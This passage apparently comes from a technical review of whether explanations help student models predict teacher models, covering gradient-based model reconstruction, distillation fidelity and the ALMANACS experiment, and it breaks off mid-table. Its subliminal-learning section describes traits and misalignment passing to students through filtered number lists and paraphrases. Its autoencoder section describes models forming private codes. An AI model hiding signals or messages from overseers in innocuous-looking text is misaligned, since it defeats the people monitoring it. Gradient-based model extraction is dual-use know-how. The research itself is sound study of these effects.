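Experiments with other kinds of teaching material give partial answers. Raghu and colleagues learned example weights with a small image network as the student, then reused them unchanged to train two larger networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Both learned faster than without the weights. The weights were optimised over 1,500 steps and still helped when training ran for 25,000. They were learned with the compute-heavy method that traces back through the whole of training, but Raghu and colleagues report that commentaries learned jointly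 with a student, as in SMaT, could also help new networks. However, their students learned the correct labels rather than imitating a teacher model.

*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) tests whether explanations optimised for one language model also teach another. It trains a model to rewrite worked solutions so that they teach better, using a reward that depends on a student model. The researchers trained three rewriters, each with a different reward student, and used each one to teach Llama3.2-3B. On mathematics benchmarks, Llama3.2-3B averaged 33.9 when it had also supplied the reward, 33.0 when the reward came from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from another family, and 32.3 when it came from the smaller Llama3.2-1B. On general benchmarks, the scores were 55.8, 55.2 and 55.1 respectively.

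A mismatch between students thus lowered scores by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The researchers conclude that the rewriting generalises across students. These scores only compare one rewriter with another, so they don't measure what share of the total benefit remained after the change. They also count correct answers, and a student can get better at mathematics without getting better at predicting any particular model.

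Changing how the student learns may matter more than changing the model. Hong and Roth scored the same explanations by how much they helped a language model that read them in its prompt and by how much they helped a student trained on them. How well the two rankings agreed varied substantially with the type of explanation. They point out that the first score favours explanations that are immediately useful, while the second favours those that work as a training signal. SMaT optimises only for the second, using an attention penalty that isn't applied when a student reads explanations in a prompt, so its gains on film reviews may not hold for an in-context student.

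## How much an explanation can carry

If the only aim is to make a student agree with the teacher, no explanation can do better than the teacher's weights, because a student with the same architecture could load them and match the teacher exactly. But reading the roughly 110 million weights of a classifier built on BERT-base would not help a person predict how it will classify a film review.

Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge this as an apparent bug in their protocol, though they consider a list of weights a reasonable explanation of a simple model. The loan model with eight candidate rules is simple enough, because its weights would be eight numbers, seven of them zero, and anyone could read the rule off the list.

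Nobody hands out the weights of a large model as an explanation. Some ordinary attributions come surprisingly close to doing so.

### Recovering a model from its gradients

Several attribution methods start from the gradient, the output's sensitivity to each part of the input. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied how quickly gradients give away the model behind them. Their simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each of d inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

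f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

If x₁ rises by 1, f rises by w₁, whatever the other inputs are. The gradient is therefore the list of weights, which is the same for every input. Suppose a lender computes a score as 2 × income − 3 × debts + 1 × years in the job. The gradient is (2, −3, 1) for every applicant, so a student who sees it for one applicant can score all the others.

A student who sees only scores gets one equation per applicant. Someone with an income of 4, debts of 1 and 2 years in the job scores 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, so the student learns that 4w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃ = 7. The true weights satisfy this equation, but so do the weights (1, 1, 1). The student needs three equations to find three weights, and d equations to find d weights. Gradient × input gives the student as much information as the plain gradient. For this applicant it is (8, −3, 2), and dividing each number by its input gives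 the weights.

Milli and colleagues then prove a result for two-layer networks with h hidden units:

f(x) = w₁ · max(A₁ · x, 0) + … + w_h · max(A_h · x, 0)

Here each A_i is a list of d weights. A hidden unit contributes to the output for some inputs and is switched off for the rest. As long as no unit switches, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. When unit i switches, the gradient changes by exactly w_i A_i, which is that unit's share of the network. The reconstruction method uses this in three steps:

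1. It draws a random line through the space of inputs and searches along it, halving the interval each time, for two neighbouring points with different gradients.
2. It subtracts one gradient from the other, which gives w_i A_i except for its sign, and repeats the search until it has found all h units.
3. It works out the signs by solving 2h linear equations built from the network's outputs.

The theorem assumes that the lists A_i are linearly independent, so there cannot be more hidden units than inputs. With high probability, the method then recovers a network that computes the same function as the original, using on the order of h log h queries regardless of d. With outputs alone, any method needs on the order of d × h queries. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. A query that returns both a gradient and an output supplies 785 numbers, so 100 queries could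 in principle be enough, compared with 78,500 for outputs alone.

The method works only for two-layer networks, so for their experiments Milli and colleagues trained a student on a loss that any network can use:

loss = ‖∇f(x) − ∇s(x)‖² + λ · (loss on the teacher's outputs)

The first term is the squared difference between the teacher's gradient and the student's. The table gives the approximate number of images that students needed to reach a given performance. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. Each student had the same design as its teacher.

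| Teacher | Images with gradients | Images with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, MNIST | 1 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |

For two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of images a student needed about tenfold. SmoothGrad worked practically the same as plain gradients. Students could learn even from random noise. After 10 noise images with gradients, a student of the MNIST convolutional network classified 84 percent of real digits correctly, compared with 71 percent after 10,000 noise images with outputs but no gradients. These percentages measure agreement with the correct digits rather than with the teacher, so they are not quite simulation accuracies, but the student could have learned the digits only from the teacher.

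A survey of privacy attacks, *SoK* (2026), describes a later method, MEGEX, that also needs no real data. Under its assumptions, a student that receives the teacher's gradients as explanations makes the same training updates as one with full access to the teacher.

People learn much less from gradients than networks do. In the study by Colin and colleagues, plain gradient heat maps gave people modest gains. A teaching gain measured on a network depends on how much information an explanation contains in a form a network can learn from, so for raw gradients it is a poor guide to what a person would learn.

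### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Gradients at least look like technical data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can pass on information through text that appears to have nothing to do with it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model receives an instruction that it loves a certain animal, for instance owls. This model is the teacher.
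2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask this student about its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud's student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Code and mathematical reasoning also transmitted such preferences. Number lists from a teacher trained to behave badly in general made its students misaligned too, although the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

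Cloud's team mostly failed to produce the effect when teacher and student were different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the team's theoretical explanation, which concerns models that start from the same weights. For small changes, the core of the argument takes only a few lines. Let the teacher begin with weights θ₀ and shift them by Δ when it acquires the trait. Its output on any input x then changes by about g · Δ, where g lists how much each weight affects that output. A student that still has the weights θ₀ is off by g · Δ, so a training step of size η moves its weights by

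η (g · Δ) g

The product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moves towards the teacher:

η (g · Δ) g · Δ = η (g · Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever x is. A list of numbers can move the student toward the teacher as well as an essay about owls can. If the student had started from different weights, its g would differ from the teacher's, and the product could be positive or negative.

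*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that instructing the teacher to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along this direction removed more than half of the preference it had acquired. The same vector has little meaning in a model that represents concepts differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. Noise should have weakened the transfer if the numbers carried the trait through real associations, such as cats and their nine lives.

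Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. The effect peaked at a medium number of added weights and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student chose wolves 50.4 percent of the time with the system prompt used in its training and 12.9 percent without a system prompt, against a baseline of 8.9 percent. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model.

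They also tested the shared-base condition more thoroughly, with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose training histories are known. For each combination, they trained many students on a biased teacher's number lists and counted how many came to prefer the animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in preference among those students only.

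| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base, but it is usually rare and weak. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it had harmed the students' general language ability.

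The difference between same-model and cross-model pairs shrinks when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. In that setting, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from another model passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model. Some of this signal was overt, because the probabilities included those of animal names, and removing these sharply reduced the transfer.

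Subliminal learning can make a student more like its teacher without any intelligible content, so these experiments bear directly on teaching gain, though none of them calculated it. If a student trains on rationales written by a teacher with the same base model, part of its gain could come from subliminal learning, even if every rationale is false. The student without explanations trains on the teacher's answers, which may carry the same signal, so subtracting its score may remove some of the effect. But a one-word answer can carry far less of the signal than a hundred-word rationale. One could estimate the remaining effect by training a third student on the teacher's answers plus unrelated text by the same teacher, since any gain from that text cannot be due to the explanations.

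### Restricting the form of the explanation

Pruthi and colleagues limit explanations to formats that people can read, which works well for attributions. Gradients reduced to highlights taught BERT-base nothing, whereas Milli's students had received the full gradient. A useful explanation loses fairly little under this limit. When Pruthi and colleagues gave students the teacher's complete attention weights instead of highlights, accuracy rose by 0.9 points with 500 reviews and 0.1 with 2,000.

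Readability offers much less protection when explanations are sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method in which one model describes an activation, a vector inside a language model, in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards the first model when the second succeeds. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this reward does not require readable text. The descriptions stay in fluent English because training starts with ordinary summaries and then penalizes drift from that style. A fluent description may also identify an activation without describing it correctly, much as a shelf mark can locate a book without describing its plot.

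Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, observed this in small synthetic settings where the facts behind each activation were known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the two models developed private codes, meaning false statements that the second model needed to rebuild the activation. Dingeto exposed the codes by swapping in a second model that had trained separately. The share of coded statements that mattered to the rebuilding then fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true statements kept their value. The same check would suit SMaT's explanations.

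Pruthi and colleagues had every attribution method highlight the same share of words, but highlights of equal length can still carry very different amounts of information. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to highlight 20 words in a 200-word review, so the choice can carry up to 90 bits, while the predicted label carries one. The trivial highlights in their experiment were as long as the others and contained only that one bit. Text can hold even more information for its length. Šekrst and Geld report that descriptions of four or five short fragments were enough to recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations of three Claude models. A length limit does prevent an explanation from being a copy of the model's weights, and it stops a method from winning by highlighting more words.

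### Changing the student or the wording

Pruthi and colleagues included students whose architecture differed from the teacher's, because such students cannot load the teacher's weights. Gradients can still teach these students because they are taken with respect to the inputs, which every student shares. When Milli and colleagues trained a two-layer student on a one-layer teacher, gradients cut the number of images needed about a hundredfold. The reduction was about tenfold when a one-layer student learned from a two-layer teacher and when VGG11 learned from ResNet-18, but ResNet-18 gained very little from VGG11's gradients.

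Choosing a student from another model family protects considerably against hidden signals when the data are number lists, but rationales are a harder case. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, although Gisler and colleagues note that some of the text in one study still had detectable associations with the trait. SMaT's students apparently shared their teachers' starting weights, so they had little of this protection.

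A model can pass on a preference through its paraphrases, even though paraphrasing should remove a signal that depends on exact wording. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a particular animal, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. They discarded paraphrases that contained words related to the animal, and any that a second model scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for keeping the original meaning. They then trained students, also built on GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. The students chose their teacher's animal more often than students of a neutral teacher did, by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. The 3.6-point difference for owls could be chance. Paraphrases of insults to dolphins, such as a remark about a dolphin's "bloated appearance", raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

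A rationale reworded by the model that wrote it may thus keep the hidden signal, so an unrelated model should do the rewriting, though that may not be enough. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones, matching only how often the teacher had used each number. These lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. A light paraphrase that keeps most of the words the original model uses most often could preserve a similar signal.

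An explanation that survives paraphrasing may also be inaccurate. Dingeto tested a publicly released pair of models built on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, in which the first describes activations in words and the second rebuilds them from the descriptions. The second model rebuilt activations about as well from paraphrased descriptions, which argues against a secret code in the wording. But when Dingeto changed specific claims one at a time to false alternatives, only about 2 percent of the changes made the rebuilding noticeably worse. The test is insensitive and probably misses some claims that matter, but the score depended mostly on the general topic of the text, and a description with the right topic and wrong details would have passed.

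## Teaching the task or teaching the teacher's behaviour

Explanations can also teach a student to do the task itself, and many experiments with language models score the student on that alone. Let y(x) be the correct answer to a question x. The student's correctness is

C(S) = (number of test questions x with S(x) = y(x)) / (number of test questions)

Simulation accuracy, A(S, T), has the teacher's answer T(x) in place of y(x).

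### Explaining a limited share of the questions

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether a strong language model can help a weaker one by explaining questions to it. Hase and Bansal had earlier studied how well people simulate a model, but here the weaker model was scored on whether its answers were correct.

In the main experiments, Flan-T5-XL taught Flan-T5-Large, which has 780 million parameters, and LLaMA-65B taught LLaMA-7B. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, GSM8k (school mathematics problems) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions, such as whether a snowy owl could survive in the Sonoran Desert). On GSM8k the teacher gave only the first step of its solution, because the whole solution would contain the answer.

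The student learns in context from four to eight worked examples. On each test question, it either writes its own reasoning before answering or receives the teacher's explanation and only answers. The budget is the share of test questions that the teacher may explain, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20. The researchers checked up to 100 explanations by hand for explicit answers, but a list of facts can reveal the answer to a yes/no question without stating it.

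When the teacher explained every StrategyQA question, Flan-T5-Large's accuracy rose from 58.5 to 63.0 percent and LLaMA-7B's from 61.1 to 69.4. Human-written explanations raised both students above 81 percent. LLaMA-65B's accuracy fell from 77.6 to 69.1 percent when it had to rely on explanations from LLaMA-7B, a weaker model. If LLaMA-65B was adopting LLaMA-7B's wrong answers, it had become better at predicting LLaMA-7B, but the researchers did not measure how often the two models agreed.

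### Choosing which questions to explain

With a limited budget, the teacher should explain the questions on which an explanation will make the most difference. To find them, it builds a model of the student:

1. The teacher reads a few questions together with the student's answers, given once after the student's own reasoning and once after the teacher's explanation.
2. For a new question, the teacher imitates the student in both situations. This gives two estimates of the student's probability of answering correctly, c_pre without the teacher's explanation and c_post with it.
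3. The teacher ranks the questions by expected utility, U = c_post − c_pre, and explains them from the top until the budget runs out.

A question where the student is expected to go from 0.3 to 0.8 therefore comes before one where it is expected to go from 0.90 to 0.95. Here the teacher predicts the student, which is the reverse of a simulation test.

The table gives Flan-T5-Large's correctness on StrategyQA, in percent, for several ways of choosing the questions. Without explanations it scores 58.5.

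| Questions the teacher explains first | 20% explained | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Highest expected utility, correct answers known | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| Highest expected utility, teacher's answers used instead | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Highest utility from the student's real probabilities | 76.6 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 63.0 |
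| Lowest expected utility, correct answers known | 53.0 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 53.4 | 62.5 |

The student does better when the teacher explains a well-chosen 40 percent of the questions than when it explains all of them. This is because the teacher's explanations of the last questions in the ranking are likely to turn right answers into wrong ones.

Much of this gain depends on the teacher having the correct answers, which let it withhold explanations that lead to wrong ones. In the third row, the teacher uses its own answers instead, so it ranks a question high if the explanation should move the student toward the teacher's answer. It therefore chooses questions for their effect on agreement, while the student is still scored on correctness. When the teacher is Flan-T5-XL, which is right on only 68.1 percent of the questions, most of the advantage over random choice disappears. LLaMA-65B is right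 on 77.6 percent. With 20 percent of questions explained, its student, LLaMA-7B, scored 66.2 when the teacher used its own answers, 66.5 when it had the correct ones, and 62.3 when questions were chosen at random.

Saha and colleagues also tried to personalise the explanations by giving the teacher examples of human explanations that had turned this student's wrong answers into right ones. The ordinary teacher saw randomly chosen human explanations. The personalised explanations were shorter. When asked whether Brooke Shields could succeed at the University of Pennsylvania, the ordinary teacher wrote that she is an actress and that the university belongs to the Ivy League, and the student answered no. The personalised teacher wrote that she had attended Princeton, and the student answered yes. When the teacher explained 20 percent of the questions, personalising added 1.5 points for Flan-T5-Large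 and 2.4 for LLaMA-7B. The LLaMA-7B gain has a p-value of 0.09, so it could be luck.

### When the explanations stop

One of the experiments withheld explanations at test time. In each of five rounds, LLaMA-65B chose and explained two questions, and LLaMA-7B added them to its prompt with their explanations. LLaMA-7B then answered new questions alone. After five rounds it got 61.6 percent right, compared with 57.9 percent when its prompt contained only questions and answers. The advantage ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 points across the rounds.

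This resembles a teaching gain, but it measures how often the student answers correctly rather than how well it predicts the teacher. The gain may also have little to do with LLaMA-65B in particular, because examples with explanations show the student how to reason step by step and bare answers do not. LLaMA-7B did about as well (61.1 percent) with worked examples written by people, but scored only 53.9 percent when the prompt contained its own explanations and answers.

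### Misleading explanations

Saha and colleagues tried two ways of misleading the student. In the first, the teacher wrote its usual explanations, with no instruction to write anything false, but started with the questions where they should help least. With 60 percent of the questions explained, the student was right only 50.8 percent of the time, which is about chance (last row of the table).

In the second case, the teacher's prompt contained wrong answers and altered human explanations, such as one describing the Sonoran as one of the snowiest mountains in the world. The teacher imitated them, but it first explained the questions where an explanation seemed most likely to help. With explanations for 60 percent of the questions, the student scored 68.7 percent, compared with 71.2 percent with honest explanations and 58.5 percent with none. Many of the explanations were still useful, so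 the false ones did less harm than a bad choice of questions to explain.

If a student is scored on correctness, every wrong answer it learns from the teacher counts as a failure. But suppose a teacher treats the Sonoran as a snowy mountain range and so answers that the owl would survive. Its false explanation accurately describes its own behaviour, and a student that learns to answer yes has learned to predict the teacher.

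### Training small models on a large model's reasoning

Saha's students read explanations in a prompt. In rationale distillation, the student trains on them. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The teacher answers training questions whose correct answers the researchers know, writing its reasoning r before each answer.
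2. The researchers throw away every example in which the teacher's answer is wrong.
3. The student trains to write the teacher's reasoning and answer when it receives the question, by minimising the sum of −log p(r, T(x) | x) over the remaining examples.

The second step makes sense if the aim is a capable small model. But it removes all direct evidence of how the teacher goes wrong, because the teacher is right in every remaining example. Pruthi and colleagues trained their students on the teacher's mistakes as well.

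Rationale distillation does not always improve correctness. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics solutions, and most became less accurate. Distillation helped on most of 15 other tasks, which they had picked because the teachers far outperformed the students. On those tasks, stronger teachers produced better students mainly by supplying more correct examples, and the quality of their reasoning mattered less.

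### How correctness can rise while agreement falls

The table shows invented answers to eight yes/no questions. The teacher is right on the first four and wrong on the last four. The student answers once before it learns from the teacher's explanations and once after.

| Question | Correct answer | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | no |
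| 3 | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Student correct | | | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Student agrees with teacher | | | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The explanations taught the student enough about the subject to correct three mistakes, two of which the teacher had also made. If the test had included only questions 1 to 4, the student's agreement with the teacher would have risen from three answers to four, and the student would have seemed to be learning to predict the teacher.

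The difference between the two scores depends only on the questions the teacher gets wrong:

A − C = (share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where only the student is right)

Neither share can be larger than the teacher's error rate, so A and C can never differ by more than that.

When a student is already more accurate than its teacher, further gains in accuracy lower the highest possible agreement between them. Flan-T5-Large taught the larger Flan-T5-XL, using expected utility and access to the correct answers to choose which questions to explain. The student's accuracy rose from 68.1 to 72.6 percent when 60 percent of the questions were explained. Because Flan-T5-Large was right on only 58.5 percent, the highest possible agreement fell from about 90 to 86 percent.

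### Measurements of agreement

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, measured how often students and teachers gave the same final answer, which is often called fidelity. Some students learned from a teacher by one of three distillation methods. Others trained on the same kind of mathematics problems with solution steps written by ChatGPT.

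On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, distillation raised a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student's agreement with its 14-billion-parameter teacher from 73.7 to 84.7 percent. The student's accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points, depending on the method, and the teacher was right on 96 percent of the problems, so better arithmetic is enough to explain all or nearly all of the 11-point rise in agreement. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, agreement rose by 10.4 points and accuracy by only 4 to 9. The formula above implies that the student moved slightly closer to the teacher on problems the teacher got wrong.

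Ramesh and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.63 between student performance and agreement with the teacher on MultiArith, and suggest that good students depart from their teachers. That can hardly be true if good students are those with the most correct answers, since all the teachers were right on at least 92 percent of those problems. They describe two similar correlations as measuring performance by the improvement from distillation, and this one probably does too. Small students had the most room to improve and improved the most, but they could still agree with their teachers less than large students did.

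Agreement can also rise with correctness. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on the probabilities a teacher of the same design gave each possible answer. Across several amounts of data, the more a student's accuracy benefited from the teacher, the more its agreement with the teacher rose, though agreement never reached 100 percent. Some of this link is automatic when the teacher is usually right.

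The teacher's errors are more informative, and the evidence on whether students inherit them is mixed. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares classifiers of particle-collision data. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs, but on some inputs where students did better without a teacher, distillation moved them towards the teacher's mistakes. *ErrOPD* (2026) describes a language model trained to put a made-up product code in seventh place on a list. The model did so in 18.5 percent of samples. Its students never wrote the code in 4,800 samples, although one of the two training methods passed on the tendency to depart from real codes there.

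Students often reason less like their teachers than their scores suggest. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical reasoning written by a much larger DeepSeek model. The student's accuracy on exam questions, by majority vote over 64 attempts, rose from 74.7 to 84.4 percent. But the share of its reasoning steps that a language model judged to contain factual errors also rose, from 30.6 to 50.3 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the teacher. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model wrote them found the same ranking among the teacher and the student before and after training. Most of the newly correct answers were on questions where the right option had already been the student's second choice, so the training mainly changed the outcome of close votes.

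Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six students of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the same models before distillation. Average correctness rose from 85.7 to 90.0 percent. The students wrote about as much as the teacher overall, but they were no better than before at writing longer reasoning on the same problems as the teacher. The correlation between student and teacher reasoning length was 0.39 before distillation and 0.32 after, a drop that chance could explain (p = 0.09).

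A student can also copy the teacher well but fail at the task. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) analysed a mathematical model in which the correct answers depend on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. They proved that as this factor matters more, the student's error on the real task grows, but its error in copying the teacher stays the same.

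This evidence suggests that rationale distillation often makes a student agree more with its teacher, but mostly because the student gets more answers right. None of these comparisons includes a student trained on the same teacher's answers without the reasoning, so none measures a teaching gain.

### What an experiment needs to tell them apart

The training examples should include the teacher's wrong answers, and the test should report agreement separately for the questions the teacher gets wrong. On a yes/no question the teacher gets wrong, the student agrees with the teacher only if it is also wrong, so getting better at the task lowers agreement while learning to predict the teacher raises it. With four options, two models that are both wrong will choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance, if their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Agreement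 on errors has to exceed both that rate and the same student's agreement before training.

If a question has no correct answer, such as which of two holidays the teacher would recommend, learning the task cannot help the student predict the teacher's answer. The experimenter can also pair the teacher's answers with explanations from a different model. If these help the student just as much, the gain did not come from information specific to the teacher.

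Language models can answer the same question differently each time. Cui and Pei (2026) point out in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that the usual practice of training on one sampled answer per question discards this variation. Testing on one sampled answer can also be misleading. If a teacher answers yes 70 percent of the time and no otherwise, a student that always answers yes will match a single sampled answer 70 percent of the time, while a perfect copy of the teacher will match it only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Experimenters therefore need to sample several of the teacher's answers to each test question and compare how often the teacher and the student give each answer.

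## A language model learning from explained examples in its prompt

Explanations in the prompt may help an in-context student. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) cites a 2022 experiment in which language models did better at a task when their prompts contained worked examples with an explanation after each answer. But predicting a particular model is a different task, and in *ALMANACS* (2023), Mills, Su and colleagues found no kind of explanation that reliably helped with it.

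The teachers in their experiment were two small open models, Flan-Alpaca with 3 billion parameters and Vicuna with 7 billion. The student was GPT-4. Each test question went through three steps:

1. The researchers picked the ten training questions closest in meaning to the test question.
2. GPT-4 received these ten questions, the teacher's probability of answering yes to each, and an explanation of each answer.
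3. GPT-4 read the test question without any explanation, reasoned step by step, and estimated the probability that the teacher would answer yes.

In the control condition, GPT-4 received the same ten questions and probabilities without explanations. The researchers calculated the teacher's probability of answering "yes" directly from its output, as the weight on words like "yes" divided by the total weight on words like "yes" and "no". They therefore did not have to sample the teacher's answers, and a perfect student would have an error of zero.

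### Questions with no right answer

Mills and colleagues used yes/no questions with no agreed answer, so that the student couldn't score well simply by knowing or learning the task. The questions cover twelve topics related to AI safety, including hiring, moral dilemmas and potentially harmful requests. In one, a doctor can save either two convicted criminals who need organ transplants or a famous pianist with injured hands, and the model has to choose whether to save the pianist.

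A student could not have predicted both teachers well by guessing what language models usually answer, because the teachers often disagreed. In most groups of similar questions, their probabilities of answering yes differed by more than 0.2 on average. In many groups, the questions that made one teacher more likely to answer yes did not do the same for the other.

### New phrases at test time

Each question comes from a template, a short scenario with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each blank, so a single template can produce about 759,000 questions. The test questions include phrases that never appear in the training questions. In one template about a group of patients who have been in an accident, for example, the training questions mention a car accident but not a boating accident.

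This shift is meant to make imitation harder. If the test questions closely resembled the training questions, a student could estimate an answer from the most similar ones without learning what the teacher responds to. A logistic regression (a simple statistical model) trained on each template's questions did significantly worse on the test questions than on held-out questions with familiar phrases.

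GPT-4 wrote 6,812 templates, and the researchers discarded those on which the teacher's answers hardly varied. For each topic, they kept the 15 templates that were hardest for the logistic regression. Each template supplied 500 training questions and 50 test questions, for totals of 90,000 and 9,000 per teacher.

### Measuring the error

The main measure is the KL divergence between the teacher's answer and the student's estimate. If the teacher's probability of answering yes is y and the student's estimate is s, the error on that question is

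error = y · log(y/s) + (1 − y) · log((1 − y)/(1 − s))

Suppose the teacher's probability is 0.8 and the student estimates 0.6. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), which is 0.230 − 0.139, or 0.09. An estimate of 0.99 would give an error of 0.43, although both estimates miss by about 0.2. The error is much larger when the student is nearly certain and the teacher is not.

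### The null result

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation:

- A counterfactual was the most similar training question on which the teacher's probability differed by more than 0.2, together with that probability.
- A rationale was the teacher's own account of its answer, which it wrote after seeing the question and its probability of answering yes.
- An attention explanation listed the 25 words or word fragments with the most attention in the teacher's last layer.
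- An integrated-gradients explanation listed the 25 with the highest scores from that method.

Attention and integrated gradients had been among the best methods for Pruthi and colleagues' fine-tuned students. The table gives the average error over all twelve topics and includes two simple predictors that do not use GPT-4.

| Predictor | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
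| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, rationales | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No explanation lowered the average error by more than 0.01. Two other measures, the average gap between the probabilities and the correlation between their rankings, gave similar results. GPT-4's small lead over logistic regression means little, because the researchers chose the templates on which logistic regression did worst.

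The only improvement in the table, from 0.10 to 0.09 with counterfactuals, may come from extra examples rather than from explanation. Each counterfactual is another training question with the teacher's answer, so the student given counterfactuals saw up to twenty examples, while the control student saw ten.

Explanations sometimes made a larger difference on a single topic. The table shows some of the largest changes in each direction.

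| Topic | Teacher | Explanation | Error without | Error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Flan-Alpaca | Counterfactuals | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Harmful requests | Vicuna | Counterfactuals | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Blame in personal disputes | Flan-Alpaca | Attention | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Sycophancy | Flan-Alpaca | Attention | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Hiring decisions | Vicuna | Rationales | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Situational awareness | Vicuna | Rationales | 0.12 | 0.27 |

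These changes look mostly like noise. Four kinds of explanation, twelve topics and two teachers make 96 comparisons with the control. To two decimal places, explanations lowered the error in 38 of them, raised it in 31 and left it unchanged in 27.

The worst result was for rationales on situational awareness, a topic with questions about the model's own abilities, but this result depends on the error measure. The average gap between GPT-4's estimates and Vicuna's probabilities was 0.12 both with and without rationales, so the KL divergence probably rose because a few estimates were confident and wrong. Without this topic, the average error with Vicuna's rationales would be 0.08, the same as with no explanations.

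### A teacher whose rule is known

A null result could mean that GPT-4 cannot learn from explanations in this format. Mills and colleagues tested this by replacing the teacher with a simple, known formula. The formula gives each of the five phrases in a question a score, multiplies each score by its own weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability.

In one question, a doctor must choose between treating fifty people from a car accident and treating a single child with acute respiratory distress syndrome. The table shows how the formula produces its answer.

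| Phrase | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty people | −0.02 | 1.05 | −0.02 |
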